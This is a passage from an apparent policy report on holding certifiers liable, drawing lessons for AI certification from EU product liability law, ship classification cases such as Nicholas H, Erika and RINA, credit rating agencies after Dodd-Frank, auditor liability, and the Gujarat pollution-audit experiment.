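The EU's main law on compensation for dangerous products changes sooner. The new Product Liability Directive, Directive 2024/2853, covers products that reach the market after 9 December 2026 and expressly treats software, including AI, as a product. An injured person must prove that the product was defective and that the defect caused her harm, but not that anyone was careless.

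The manufacturer and the maker of any defective component are liable first. If the manufacturer is outside the EU, the victim can also claim from the importer or the manufacturer's authorised representative in the EU, and if there is neither, from the company that handled storage and delivery. Distributors and online marketplaces can be liable in narrower circumstances, and anyone who substantially modifies a product takes on a manufacturer's liability for it. The directive does not include notified bodies or other certifiers among the liable parties, but it leaves other national claims intact, so a victim can still sue a certifier for negligence.

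The directive also makes it easier to sue the manufacturer. A court can order the manufacturer to disclose relevant evidence, and must presume the product was defective if it refuses. The court must also presume a defect if the product broke a mandatory safety requirement meant to prevent the kind of harm that occurred. Violating the AI Act could trigger this presumption. The manufacturer can rebut both presumptions. A certificate does not shield the manufacturer from liability. The manufacturer can escape liability if the defect resulted from complying with a legal requirement, but harmonised standards are voluntary, so following one would not normally be enough.

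*Scaling, Lock-In, and Proxy Compliance* (Burnat and Davidson, 2026) presents a mathematical model that gives a reason to put this kind of liability on the developer. In the model, a developer reduces risk only as far as the expected penalty makes worthwhile, and that penalty depends on how likely evidence of wrongdoing is to emerge. Because openness produces evidence, the developer is only as open to auditors as its customers' purchasing rules require. Liability tied to harm still gives the developer a reason to reduce risk even where inspectors find little. The model is theoretical, and real claims depend more on evidence than it suggests, since the victim must still prove the defect.

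The directive may be of little use if the manufacturer is insolvent. It does not require manufacturers to carry insurance or member states to create compensation schemes for victims who cannot recover from anyone, though states may use such schemes. If the maker of the scan reader went bankrupt and no importer or other company was liable, the patient would have to try to prove, as PIP's victims did, that the certifier had been careless.

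The directive also covers only certain harms, mainly death, physical or medically recognised psychological injury, damage to property and loss of data. If a biased program rejected a woman for a job, she could not use the directive to claim her lost wages. The AI Liability Directive, which the Commission proposed in September 2022, might have helped her. She would still have had to prove fault under national law, but a court could have ordered the provider or the employer to disclose evidence about the high-risk system. If she proved fault, the court could in some circumstances have presumed that the fault led to the program's decision.

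That presumption might also have helped people suing certifiers, because the proposal did not limit it to claims against providers and users. A patient who proved that a notified body had been careless could have argued that the court should presume a link between its carelessness and the missed tumour. But the proposed disclosure duty did not cover certifiers, and she would probably have needed their files to prove carelessness. In February 2025 the Commission announced that it would withdraw the proposal because it expected no agreement.

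## Ship classification societies

Private certifiers called classification societies have approved merchant ships for well over 150 years. Shipowners pay them to check that ships are sound. Cargo owners who sued one society in London lost, and so did the Spanish government when it sued another in New York. But French courts held the Italian society RINA liable for an oil spill. In September 2026, a court in Genoa ordered RINA to pay more than €60 million to relatives of people who had died on a ferry.

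### What a classification society does

A classification society writes technical rules for building and maintaining ships. Its surveyors attend a ship's construction, and if the ship meets the rules, the society "classes" it. They return for periodic surveys and whenever the ship is damaged. If the owner ignores a repair they recommend, the society can suspend or cancel the ship's class. One organisation does the work that the EU AI Act divides between standards bodies and notified bodies.

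Shipowners need their ships classed for commercial reasons. In the House of Lords case *Marc Rich & Co AG v Bishop Rock Marine Co Ltd* (1995), Lord Steyn explained that nobody could insure an unclassed ship and its cargo at a reasonable price, and that no sensible charterer would hire one.

Societies also inspect ships for governments. The SOLAS Convention, an international treaty on safety at sea, makes the country whose flag a ship flies responsible for inspecting it, but the country may delegate the inspections to a society. The society then issues a statutory certificate, which confirms on the country's behalf that the ship meets international treaties such as SOLAS, in addition to a class certificate, which confirms that the ship meets the society's own rules. The country must still guarantee that the inspections are complete and efficient.

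### The Nicholas H

The *Marc Rich* case is better known by the name of the ship, the *Nicholas H*. In February 1986 she was carrying lead and zinc from South America when her hull cracked, and she anchored off Puerto Rico. At the urging of the US Coast Guard, the owners called in their classification society, Nippon Kaiji Kyokai (NKK). Its surveyor recommended permanent repairs, which would have meant unloading the cargo and putting the ship in dry dock. The owners objected, and on 2 March the surveyor let her sail with temporary repairs. The welding cracked the next day, and on 9 March she sank, without loss of life.

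The cargo was worth more than $6 million. The law limits a shipowner's liability according to the ship's tonnage, so the shipowners settled for about $500,000, and the cargo owners sued NKK for the remaining $5.7 million. The courts assumed, for the sake of argument, that the surveyor's carelessness had sunk the ship. They had to decide only whether NKK owed the cargo owners a duty of care. The trial judge thought it did, but the Court of Appeal disagreed, and the House of Lords upheld its decision by four votes to one.

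Lord Steyn, writing for the majority, relied most on the existing bargain between shipowners and cargo owners. International rules limit what a shipowner must pay for lost cargo, and both sides buy insurance on that basis. If cargo owners could recover the rest from a society, the society would pass on its insurance costs or demand an indemnity from the shipowner, who would then pay more than the limit.

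He also feared for the societies' public role. NKK was a non-profit organisation that carried out about 14,500 surveys a year, and if it owed a duty for one survey, it would be hard to deny a duty for the others. Societies might become defensive, spend staff time on lawsuits and sometimes refuse to survey "the very vessels which most urgently require independent examination". He conceded that such policy concerns were far from decisive by themselves.

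Lord Lloyd, who dissented, thought the case was simple. The surveyor had no legal power to stop the ship, but it would never have sailed against his advice. A ship repairer who carelessly used too few bolts on a cover would be liable for flooded cargo, and Lord Lloyd asked why a surveyor who carelessly told the repairer to use too few should escape liability. He didn't think charitable status should excuse the society, since hospitals are often charities and still have to take care. To prevent an unmanageable number of claims, he would have limited the duty to emergencies with cargo on board and left periodic surveys to a later case.

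Lord Lloyd was more convincing about insurance, because NKK had offered no evidence that cover would be unaffordable. Lord Steyn's point about the shipping bargain is stronger, but it applies mainly to cargo. A trader can insure lead and zinc for their full value before a voyage. A drowned sailor's family is in a very different position. Lord Lloyd thought it almost self-evident that the surveyor owed the crew a duty of care, and NKK's barrister was inclined to agree.

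### The Erika and the Prestige

Oil spills harm people and governments that have no contract with anyone on the ship. The tanker Erika, which flew Malta's flag, broke in two off Brittany in December 1999 and spilled about 20,000 tonnes of heavy fuel oil. RINA had renewed the ship's class certificate despite severe corrosion.

French prosecutors brought criminal charges, and the French state, local authorities and environmental groups claimed damages in the same proceedings. In January 2008 a Paris court convicted RINA, the oil company Total, the ship's owner and its manager. It fined RINA €375,000 and ordered the four defendants to pay about €192 million in damages between them. An appeal court raised the damages to about €200 million in 2010.

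RINA had two defences that could have protected it even if it had done the survey badly. It claimed immunity because it had acted for Malta, but the French courts held that it had given up any immunity by taking part in the proceedings without raising the point in time. It also relied on an international convention that directs claims for oil pollution to the ship's registered owner and protects others who perform services for the ship, unless they act recklessly. In September 2012 France's Cour de cassation held that RINA had been reckless and upheld its conviction and liability.

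Spain failed to hold a classification society liable for the Prestige oil spill. The tanker, classed by the American Bureau of Shipping (ABS), sank off Galicia in November 2002 and spilled most of its 77,000 tonnes of fuel oil. Spain sued ABS in New York for around $1 billion and accused it of recklessness. A federal judge ruled in 2010 that ABS had no duty to coastal states to avoid recklessness. In August 2012 the appeals court also ruled for ABS, but on narrower grounds. It found that Spain lacked the evidence to prove ABS reckless, so it did not decide whether the duty existed.

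The two results came only weeks apart, but the ships and the surveys differed, and the American appeals court left the question of duty open. As in the PIP case, the French claimants also had the help of a criminal investigation, whereas Spain had to build its own civil case. The results therefore don't show that French law is always strict with careless societies and American law always lenient.

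### LG v Rina and sovereign immunity

The ferry Al Salam Boccaccio 98 sank in the Red Sea on the night of 2 February 2006, killing more than 1,000 people. It flew Panama's flag, and RINA had classed and certified it. Survivors and relatives of the dead sued RINA in Genoa, where it has its headquarters. RINA argued that it had certified the ship on Panama's behalf and therefore shared Panama's sovereign immunity, the rule that one country's courts do not judge another country's official acts. If the immunity argument had succeeded, the case would have ended before anyone examined the surveys.

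IISTL's *Classification societies are commercial* (2020) points out that the ship's owners had chosen and paid RINA. The relatives argued that surveyors apply technical rules, which do not allow for the political decisions that immunity protects.

The Genoa court asked the EU's highest court, the Court of Justice, whether Genoa could hear the case. In *LG and Others v Rina SpA* (2020), the judges explained that a body exercises public power only if it uses powers that fall outside the ordinary law between private parties. Acting for a state under delegated powers, or serving a public purpose, is not enough in itself. EU law on ship inspection also describes immunity as a prerogative that states cannot delegate.

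According to the press release for the Court of Justice of the European Union's *Judgment in Case C-641/18* (2020), the classification society RINA could still rely on immunity so far as its work exercised Panama's public powers, and the Genoa court had to decide whether it did. But Chambers' *On the nature of classification and statutory certification of vessels* quotes the judges' view that international law does not generally recognise immunity for ordinary classification and certification work.

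Italy's highest civil court then let the case go ahead. Lloyd's List's *Compensation claim against Rina can be heard, Italian Supreme Court rules* suggested that the decision could affect lawsuits against societies worldwide after fatal accidents. (Whether government agencies that license AI, or private verifiers of AI, should have immunity is a separate question for legislatures.)

### The Genoa judgment

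On 17 September 2026 the Genoa court held RINA liable for the sinking of the Al Salam Boccaccio '98. According to the court's reconstruction, as reported in inforMARE's *Naufragio dell'Al Salam Boccaccio '98, RINA responsabile secondo il tribunale di Genova* (2026), a fire broke out in the garage, and the water used to fight it made the ship lean to starboard. To level the ship, the captain filled the port ballast tanks. The tanks' air vents opened into the garage instead of draining excess water into the sea, as they do on most ships, and the garage flooded until the ship capsized.

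The judge blamed RINA because the ship's technical documents had never properly drawn attention to the vents, and nobody had written an operating rule for the crew to address the danger. He did not blame it for the fire. The emergency manual lacked basic instructions for a leaning ship. All the documents on board were in Italian, which the Egyptian crew did not understand, although international rules forbid issuing a safety management certificate unless the crew has information in a language it knows. The judge also listed 22 other kinds of negligence, including poor checks on safety drills.

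RINA argued that the captain's mistake was so unusual that it broke the link between the surveys and the deaths. The judge answered that RINA's own omissions had led the captain to make it.

The judge's appointed experts were more cautious about causation. Preve (2026), in *Negligence by Rina*, reports that they thought the ship would most likely have been better run with better checks, but that nobody could prove those checks would have prevented the accident. The judge did not need certainty, since Italian civil courts require only that a cause be more likely than not. Still, a better-run ship would not necessarily have survived, and this looks like a weak point in the judgment. Preve also explains that parties who share the blame can each have to pay the full compensation, so RINA could have owed all of it even for a small share of the fault.

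The relatives' lawyers had asked for €300 million. Puente de Mando's *RINA Ordered to Pay Over €60 Million for 1,071 Deaths* (2026) reports that the court awarded €100,000 to €150,000 each to families who had previously received nothing, but found claims for economic losses insufficiently proven. In Egypt the shipowner had already compensated some families under inheritance rules that gave women half as much as men, and the court ordered RINA to make up the difference.

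RINA says it profoundly disagrees with the compensation ruling and points to two technical inquiries, one of them by Panama, that it says blamed the owner and the captain. Shorouk News' *بعد استئناف شركة رينا على حكم التعويض.. دفاع ضحايا عبارة السلام 98* (2026) reported in November that RINA had appealed, so the company may still pay less or nothing.

### Would liable societies refuse the worst ships?

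Lord Steyn's worry about refusals also comes up in AI auditing, where Brundage and colleagues expect auditors to avoid the riskiest systems. For ships, a refusal is not always a bad outcome. If no society will class a ship, its owner can hardly trade with it and has to repair or scrap it.

A shipowner may turn to a laxer society. Lord Lloyd noted in 1995 that the shipping industry was increasingly worried about the spread of substandard societies. Liability could make this problem worse if it fell only on large, solvent societies in countries with working courts, because dangerous ships would then move to societies that nobody can usefully sue. Requiring states to delegate only to societies that meet minimum standards, as EU law does, probably helps more than any change to the law of negligence.

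RINA's history is slight evidence against the gloomier predictions about liability. It was still a multinational business long after the Erika judgments, despite one very large award that it shared with other defendants. Its survival doesn't show how many old ships it turned away afterwards.

### The EU's caps on reimbursement

The relatives in Genoa sued the society directly. Victims may instead sue the state on whose behalf the society inspected the ship, if national law allows it. The European Parliament and Council's *Directive 2009/15/EC* (2009) governs how much of the compensation an EU state can then recover from the society. States that delegate inspections must include these terms in their agreements with societies.

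The state can claim reimbursement only after a court or arbitration has finally held it liable for an accident at sea and ordered it to compensate the victims. The court must also have found that the society's fault caused the harm. The society then owes the state money to the extent that it caused the harm, subject to these limits:

| Society's fault | Death or injury | Loss of or damage to property |
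|---|---|---|
| Wilful act or omission, or gross negligence | No cap | No cap |
| Other negligent or reckless conduct | State may set a cap of €4 million or more | State may set a cap of €2 million or more |

The table lists the lowest caps a state may set. A state can also choose a higher cap or no cap. The directive allows a cap for reckless conduct but not for gross negligence, even though the two can be hard to tell apart.

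Suppose a ferry registered in an EU state sinks, and a court orders the state to pay the victims' families €60 million. The court finds that the classification society was negligent, though not grossly so, and caused half of the harm. Without a cap, the society would owe the state €30 million. If the state has adopted the minimum cap, the society owes €4 million and taxpayers bear the other €56 million. If the court had found gross negligence, the society would owe the full €30 million, which is €26 million more than under the cap.

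The compromise keeps ordinary mistakes insurable for the society and guarantees that the families' compensation does not depend on the society's finances. It also weakens the society's financial reason to be careful, because once its liability reaches the cap, more deaths do not increase what it owes. The directive also requires states to monitor each society that works for them at least every two years, and they can suspend or withdraw its authorisation.

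These caps apply only between the state and the society. If the families sued the society directly, as the relatives did in Genoa, the directive would not limit the damages.

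## Credit rating agencies and financial auditors

Credit rating agencies judge how likely borrowers are to repay their debts, and financial auditors check companies' accounts. Both are paid by the firms they judge. American auditors have been liable to investors under a federal statute since 1933, while rating agencies long avoided this liability. In July 2010 Congress tried to make the agencies liable under the same statute. When they refused to cooperate, part of the bond market stalled and the regulator backed down.

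### Who pays for ratings

A company that borrows by selling bonds usually hires one or more agencies to grade the bonds. S&P, Moody's and Fitch issue most ratings. S&P's scale runs from AAA, the safest, down to D, for default. Grades of BBB- and above are investment grade. Bonds rated lower are speculative grade, and many pension funds and insurers avoid them or are not allowed to hold them.

Investors once paid for ratings by subscribing to the agencies' reports. In the 1970s the agencies switched to charging the issuer of the bonds, partly because photocopiers let investors pass the reports around for free, as Dimitrov, Palia and Tang (2015), in *Impact of the Dodd-Frank Act on Credit Ratings*, explain. Under this "issuer-pays" model, a borrower can shop for the agency likely to give it the best grade. Earlier research by Becker and Milbourn found that ratings from Moody's and S&P got worse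 as Fitch took business from them. (Experiments with pollution auditors in India give more direct evidence that it matters who pays.)

The worst failures involved bonds backed by American home loans. Banks pooled thousands of mortgages and sold claims on each pool in layers. The bottom layers absorbed the first losses, so the top layers could earn an AAA rating. The agencies' models underestimated how far house prices could fall across the country at once. The official American inquiry into the 2008 crisis found that 83% of the mortgage securities Moody's had rated AAA in 2006 were later downgraded. Doubts about ratings persist in newer markets, and the Royal Gazette's *Ratings understate private-credit investment risk, study finds* (2026) describes research on ratings in the $1.8 trillion private-credit market, where funds lend directly to companies.

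When investors sued credit rating agencies, the agencies argued that a rating is an opinion, which the First Amendment to the US Constitution protects as free speech. Where courts accepted this, investors had to prove that the agency knew the rating was false or recklessly ignored whether it was accurate. According to Dimitrov and colleagues, this defence stopped most lawsuits before trial.

### The refusal of July 2010

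Before a company sells securities to the American public, it must file a registration statement with the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC). Under section 11 of the Securities Act of 1933, if the statement contains a serious error, buyers can sue the company and any expert who agreed to be named as having certified the faulty part. Buyers don't have to prove that the expert was careless. To avoid liability, the expert must prove that it investigated reasonably and had good grounds to believe what it certified.

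For decades, the SEC's Rule 436(g) exempted the main rating agencies from expert liability under section 11. Companies could print a rating in the registration statement without the agency's consent as an expert. Section 939G of the US Dodd-Frank Act, passed after the financial crisis, repealed the rule from 22 July 2010. Chapman's *Repeal of Rule 436(g)* (2013) explains that an agency that consented to the use of its rating after the repeal exposed itself to section 11 liability.

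The agencies could avoid the liability by withholding consent. In the week before the change, the largest ones publicly refused to let their ratings appear in registration statements, according to Hamilton (2011).

This made little difference to ordinary corporate bonds, because companies could leave the rating out of the prospectus. But for asset-backed securities, which are bonds repaid from a pool of loans, SEC rules required the prospectus to disclose any rating that the sale depended on. Buyers wanted rated bonds, but the agencies would not allow their ratings in the prospectus.

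Ford's lending arm, Ford Motor Credit, was about to sell bonds backed by car loans. American Banker's *Ford Pushes Through with Offering Despite Problems in ABS Market* reported that the sale had collapsed after S&P, Moody's, Fitch and DBRS withdrew their ratings from public offering documents. On 22 July 2010, the SEC official in charge of company filings announced a six-month reprieve (Cross, 2010, *Statement Regarding the Registered Asset-Backed Securities Market*). In a letter to Ford that day, her staff promised not to recommend enforcement action against issuers of asset-backed securities that left the ratings out.

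American Banker's *Ford Prices ABS Amid Uncertainty* reports that Ford then sold $1.387 billion of bonds instead of the planned $1.08 billion, on better terms than it had first indicated. Investors evidently didn't mind that the agencies had accepted no liability to them in the prospectus.

The waiver was due to end on 24 January 2011, but the agencies still refused consent. On 23 November 2010 the SEC's staff extended it "pending further notice" because registered sales of these bonds could not otherwise continue (*Response of the Office of Chief Counsel*, 2010). It was still in force in January 2022, when ten organisations and individuals asked the SEC to withdraw it (Americans for Financial Reform, *Letter Calling on the SEC to Rescind the 2010 Ford Motor Credit*, 2022).

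The SEC could instead have recognised new agencies willing to accept the liability, as the attorney general of Massachusetts pointed out in a letter that Hamilton summarises. That would probably have taken months, since investors have little reason to trust an agency without a record.

The episode leaves open whether the agencies could have afforded section 11 liability, because they never had to accept it. Refusing cost them almost nothing, since issuers kept buying ratings and left them out of the prospectus. If a law makes a certifier liable only with its consent, and the market cannot function without its certificate, the certifier can block the law by refusing consent.

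### Ratings after Dodd-Frank

The agencies could not avoid other parts of the Act. Section 933 made fraud claims easier to bring, since investors now had to allege only that an agency had knowingly or recklessly failed to make a reasonable investigation. It also removed the legal protection that ratings had as forward-looking statements. The SEC gained new powers to punish agencies for inaccurate ratings.

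Dimitrov and colleagues tested whether this pressure improved ratings. Agencies might have worked harder, or they might only have lowered their ratings, since investors sue over ratings that prove too high and almost never over ratings that prove too low. The study compared ratings of American corporate bonds before and after the Act, controlling for differences in the issuers' finances. It covered 26,625 ratings from January 2006 to May 2012, of which 8,019 came after the Act.

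Ratings became more cautious after the Act. The odds that a bond received a speculative grade were 1.19 times as high as before, and the odds of a "false warning", meaning a speculative grade for a bond that did not default within a year, were 1.84 times as high. Investors also reacted less to downgrades. A downgrade cut a bond's price by 1.02% on average before the Act and by 0.65% afterwards. The average fall in the company's share price shrank from 2.46% to 1.25%, although that difference was only weakly significant. Bond prices reacted to upgrades about as much as before.

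The effects were strongest in industries where Fitch had little business. Dimitrov and colleagues think Moody's and S&P had more valuable reputations to protect there, so they lowered ratings further than the facts justified.

These figures are weaker evidence than they seem. In the unadjusted data, ratings improved after the Act and the share of false warnings fell from 44.8% to 39.2%, as companies recovered from the recession. The increase in false warnings appears only after the statistical model adjusts for that recovery. The definition of a false warning is also harsh on the agencies, because most speculative bonds don't default in any given year and a BB rating doesn't predict that they will. The results were similar over two years, but that is still a short period.

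More importantly, no bond in the sample defaulted within a year of receiving an investment-grade rating, so the study could not test whether liability prevents the mistake that matters most, a high rating for a bond that soon defaults. It also left out mortgage securities, where the agencies had done the most damage. The weaker reaction to downgrades is better evidence that ratings became less informative, because it comes from what investors did with their money.

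Later research on the Dodd-Frank Act has found both drawbacks and benefits. Arthur and Rabarison (2021), in *Unintended Consequences of the Dodd-Frank Act on Credit Rating Risk*, estimate that low-rated firms cut borrowing and investment after the Act compared with similar unrated firms. But *The Game Changer* (2021) finds that companies near the border between speculative and investment grade became less likely to buy a third rating to support a new bond issue, which suggests less shopping for favourable ratings.

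Certifiers of AI could face the same lopsided pressure. If an approved scan reader misses a tumour, the patient can sue the certifier, but a patient who would have benefited from a good program that the certifier rejected almost certainly can't.

### The S&P settlement and the Bathurst judgment

In February 2013 the US Justice Department sued S&P for fraud, alleging that before the financial crisis it had inflated ratings of mortgage securities to win business while telling investors that its ratings were objective. S&P argued that its claims of objectivity were too vague for anyone to rely on, but the judge let the case proceed. In February 2015 S&P agreed to pay $1.375 billion to the federal government, 19 states and the District of Columbia, without admitting that it had broken the law. The money went to governments and some public pension funds, not to investors in general.

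Australian investors won damages from the rating agency S&P for negligence, without having to prove fraud. In 2006 twelve local councils in New South Wales bought about A$16 million of "Rembrandt notes", a complex investment that the bank ABN Amro had created and S&P had rated AAA. Within two years the councils lost more than 90% of their money. A trial judge found S&P liable in 2012, and three appeal judges upheld the decision on 6 June 2014. The Federal Court of Australia's *Summary of Decisions of Interest* describes it as probably the first judgment against a rating agency for negligence and misleading conduct.

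S&P conceded on appeal that the rating was flawed. Jones Day's *Rating Agency Liability to Investors Upheld by Australian Federal Court of Appeals* (2014) explains that S&P had assumed the notes were much less volatile than it should have. ABN Amro had misrepresented information that S&P relied on, but that did not excuse S&P. The court divided the negligence damages equally between S&P, ABN Amro and the councils' financial adviser.

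S&P argued that it publishes tens of thousands of ratings that almost anyone can read, so a duty of care would make it liable to an unlimited number of people. The judges disagreed. They reasoned that S&P knew the size of the issue and the minimum investment, which meant there could be at most 80 investors, according to *Liability of Credit Rating Agencies Confirmed by Federal Court on Appeal* (Clarke and Edwards, 2014). The notes also ran for only ten years.

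S&P also warned that the decision would "turn predictions about the future into guarantees". But the duty was only to take reasonable care, so S&P would not have been liable for a carefully assigned AAA rating, even if the notes later failed.

Clarke and Edwards doubt that an English court would be so generous to investors who had not tried to assess the risk themselves. EU law is narrower too. Since 2013 it has let investors claim against an agency that broke the EU's rating rules intentionally or through gross negligence, but only if they reasonably relied on the rating.

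### Ultramares and the fear of unlimited liability

American auditors had their own protection against outsiders' claims. In 1924 the accountants Touche, Niven & Co. audited Fred Stern & Co., a rubber importer. They certified a balance sheet showing a net worth of about $1.07 million and supplied 32 signed copies, knowing that Stern would show them to lenders. But Stern was insolvent. One of its employees had written $706,843 of invented sales below the total owed by customers, and a junior accountant from Touche had included the figure without checking it.

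Ultramares, a finance company, lent Stern money after seeing one of the copies. Stern went bankrupt in January 1925. Ultramares sued Touche, and a jury awarded it $187,576.

In *Ultramares Corporation v. Touche* (Cardozo, 1931), New York's highest court accepted that a jury could find the audit careless, but held that Touche did not owe Ultramares a duty of care. Cardozo reasoned that such a duty could expose accountants to "liability in an indeterminate amount for an indeterminate time to an indeterminate class" for a single slip. However, the court ordered a new trial on whether Touche had committed fraud by certifying as a fact that the balance sheet matched the books.

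Nine years earlier, Cardozo had held a public weigher liable to a buyer who paid for more beans than he received, although the seller had hired the weigher. The weigher knew who would rely on the figure and for which sale, whereas Touche didn't know who would see its 32 copies. The Bathurst court applied much the same test, but treated a limited group of unnamed investors as definite enough.

### The liability auditors accept

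Two years after *Ultramares*, Congress made auditors liable under section 11. The statute addresses each of Cardozo's worries. Only people who bought the securities in question can sue, they cannot recover more than the public offering price, and they must sue within three years of the offering. An auditor can therefore work out its maximum liability on the day of the sale, while a certifier of medical AI cannot.

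Auditors cannot avoid this liability by withholding consent, as the rating agencies did. A company needs audited accounts to register an offering and the auditor's written consent to file them, so an auditor that refused would lose its client to a competitor. For false accounts published outside an offering, federal law usually requires investors to prove something close to fraud. Auditors still pay large sums. In 1999 Ernst & Young agreed to pay $335 million to shareholders of Cendant, whose accounts had overstated its profits for years.

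Some countries also cap auditors' liability. In Germany, an auditor of a listed company owes the company at most €16 million per audit for ordinary negligence, but its liability for gross negligence or intent is unlimited. The cap was €4 million until 2021, when Germany raised it after the collapse of the payments company Wirecard. British companies may agree a limit with their auditor if shareholders approve and the limit is fair and reasonable. The SEC is stricter and considers an auditor no longer independent if the client has promised to cover the auditor's liability.

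Supporters of caps on auditors' liability point out that only four firms audit most large companies, so a damages award that bankrupted one of them would leave those companies with very little choice of auditor. This argument justifies protecting large auditors because of their size, so it would be weak for AI certifiers if many small firms did the work, but much stronger if only two or three could assess the most advanced models.

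### Arthur Andersen and the oversight board

Arthur Andersen, once one of the five largest accounting firms, audited the energy company Enron. In 2000 it earned about $25 million from Enron for the audit and $27 million for other services. Enron went bankrupt in December 2001 after admitting that it had overstated its profits. Andersen's staff had destroyed large numbers of documents as the SEC began to investigate. A jury convicted the firm of obstructing justice in June 2002, and it stopped auditing listed companies that August. The Supreme Court overturned the conviction in 2005 because the judge had given the jury incorrect instructions. By then the firm, which had employed about 85,000 people, had almost disappeared.

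Andersen collapsed because clients began leaving after the Enron scandal broke and the criminal case took away its right to audit, not because of civil damages. Enron's investors eventually recovered about $7.2 billion, mostly from banks. Andersen contributed less than 2% of that, so investors who had relied on its audit received little compensation from the firm, even though its punishment was severe.

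In July 2002 Congress passed the Sarbanes-Oxley Act, which created the Public Company Accounting Oversight Board. The SEC appoints the board's members and approves its rules, and listed companies and brokers fund it through a compulsory fee. The board inspects the largest audit firms every year and smaller ones at least every three years. It can fine a firm or bar it from auditing listed companies. In 2024 it fined KPMG's Dutch firm $25 million after widespread cheating on internal training tests. The Act also banned auditors from selling many other services to the companies they audit and required the lead partner on each audit to change every five years.

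Unlike lawsuits, inspections can find careless work before anyone loses money, but their rigour depends on politics. The Public Company Accounting Oversight Board (PCAOB) has a rule, QC 1000, on how audit firms must monitor the quality of their own work. The board proposed dropping a requirement that the largest firms have an outside expert evaluate their systems (Law360, *PCAOB Eyes Rollbacks Of Biden-Era Quality Control Rules*). In September 2026 it voted to ease the rule (Cohn, 2026, *PCAOB relaxes QC 1000 quality control standard*). The SEC approved the changes in November, and the rule takes effect on 15 December (Bramwell, 2026, *SEC Approval of QC 1000 Amendments a 'Significant Milestone for the PCAOB'*). The board also planned to close its office for investors' interests (Cohn, 2026, *PCAOB reorganizes investor advocate and other offices*). A similar board for AI auditors would need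 protection from this kind of political pressure.

### Records and predictions

Auditors can bear liability that rating agencies refused partly because auditors mostly vouch for the past. An auditor can count stock, ask a bank to confirm a balance and ask customers to confirm what they owe. Accounting standards define what the accounts must show, and auditing standards define which checks to make. When a junior accountant adds $706,843 to the accounts without looking at an invoice, a court can recognise the mistake. An auditor that followed the standards also has a good defence, even if a clever fraud deceived it.

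A rating agency predicts whether a borrower will repay over the next ten or thirty years. It has fewer settled standards to follow than an auditor, and whether a rating proves right doesn't reliably show how carefully it was made. Rating mistakes also tend to surface together. One fall in house prices ruined thousands of mortgage ratings, whereas false accounts at one company are usually weak evidence that another company's accounts are false. An insurer can therefore spread the risk of audit failures across many clients much more easily than the risk of rating failures.

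The distinction isn't absolute, because auditors also rely on predictions when they consider whether a company is likely to survive the coming year, and a bank's accounts depend on estimates of how many loans will go bad. *Bathurst* shows that a court can judge the work behind a prediction without requiring the prediction to come true. Liability for predictions is harder to defend against and insure, but both are possible. The agencies' bargaining position probably mattered just as much in 2010, since they could refuse and still keep their customers.

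AI certificates contain both checkable statements of fact and predictions. A certifier can check whether a developer ran the safety tests it reported, whether it tested the same version it released, and whether its incident log is complete. Germer (2026) argues in *The accounting lesson Congress still hasn't applied to AI* that oversight begins too late without records made at the time and truly independent verification. Liability like an auditor's would suit these checks fairly well. A statement that a model will not help anyone build a biological weapon is closer to a credit rating, and a certifier would have good reason to refuse the same liability for it.

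## Pollution auditors in Gujarat

Factories in the Indian state of Gujarat used to choose and pay the auditors who measured their pollution, much as bond issuers pay for their own ratings. In a randomised experiment that began in 2009, economists changed who chose and paid the auditors, and who checked their work, at about half of 473 factories. Auditors at those factories became about 80% less likely to report an illegal reading as legal, although nobody had made them liable for harm from the pollution.

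### How factories bought their audits

Gujarat's High Court created the audit scheme in 1996 because government inspections were failing to control pollution. Each factory likely to pollute heavily had to hire an audit firm every year. The firm's staff visited for about a day in each of three seasons, measured the pollutants in the factory's waste water and chimney gas, and reported to the factory and the state regulator, the Gujarat Pollution Control Board.

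The formal safeguards were strong, but the regulator rarely checked the auditors' work. Audit teams needed relevant degrees and a new certificate every two years, and no firm could audit the same factory for more than three years in a row. An auditor that filed false reports could lose its certification.

In *Truth-Telling by Third-Party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms*, Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues (2013) estimate that a proper audit of a textile factory cost about 40,000 rupees ($800). Factories reported paying 24,000 rupees on average, and some reports sold for as little as 10,000. At those prices, many auditors can't have taken all the readings they reported. The regulator considered the reports useless and gave them only a cursory review. Factory owners cited this neglect when they sued, unsuccessfully, to have the scheme scrapped.

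### The experiment

The economists designed a new system with the regulator and ran a trial that included every factory required to hire a private auditor in the regions around Ahmedabad and Surat, Gujarat's two largest cities. Most were textile factories. The economists randomly assigned 233 factories to the new system for 2009 and 2010 and left the other 240 under the old one.

Under the new system, the researchers assigned each factory an auditor at random, and the factory had to accept the assignment. The auditor received a flat fee of 45,000 rupees from a central pool, enough to cover a proper audit and leave a small profit. The factory could no longer dismiss a strict auditor or withhold payment.

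Staff from engineering colleges, which did not compete for these audits, then repeated a random 20% of the auditors' readings. They arrived unannounced, usually about ten days after the auditor, and measured the same pollutants at the same places. Auditors knew there would be repeat checks but not where.

In the second year, the auditors' pay also depended on their accuracy. To put all the pollutants on one scale, the researchers subtracted the repeat reading from the auditor's reading for each pollutant, then divided the result by the standard deviation of the repeat readings, a measure of how widely they varied. They averaged the water scores and the air scores separately, then averaged those two figures. A score of 0 meant the auditor had matched the repeat readings overall. The more accurate half of the auditors earned 52,500 rupees per audit, the next quarter 40,000 and the least accurate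 quarter 35,000. The best-paid auditors earned only about $350 more per audit than the worst-paid.

Near the end of the second year, the colleges also repeated readings at factories under the old system, without warning the auditors there. About six months after the last audits, a separate survey measured pollution at 408 factories, whether or not they had filed audit reports.

### Readings just under the limit

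The clearest evidence of false reporting concerns particulate matter, the fine particles in chimney gas, which the law limited to 150 milligrams per cubic metre. Under the old system, 73% of the auditors' readings were between 75% and 100% of the limit, and only 7% were above it. In the repeat measurements, 19% were in that range and 59% were above the limit. Auditors also reported readings near the limit for some very clean factories, probably because inventing a figure cost less than measuring.

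Across all pollutants, auditors under the old system falsely reported about 29% of readings as legal. The new system cut this by 23 percentage points, to roughly 5%. Some false reporting continued, as 39% of the auditors' particulate readings under the new system were still just under the limit, compared with 14% of the repeat readings.

Some of the readings that look false may have been accurate when they were taken, because factories knew when the auditor was coming and could run their pollution controls for the visit, much as PIP hid its industrial gel before audits. But auditors arranged their visits in advance under both systems, so advance notice can't easily explain why they reported more honestly under the new one.

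In 2010, 15 of the 34 audit firms worked under both systems. These firms were 18 percentage points less likely to report a reading as legal under the new system than under the old one, so the change was not simply a result of attracting more honest auditors. Stricter qualification tests would probably have achieved little, since the same auditors were capable of doing the work properly.

### Less pollution, mostly from the dirtiest factories

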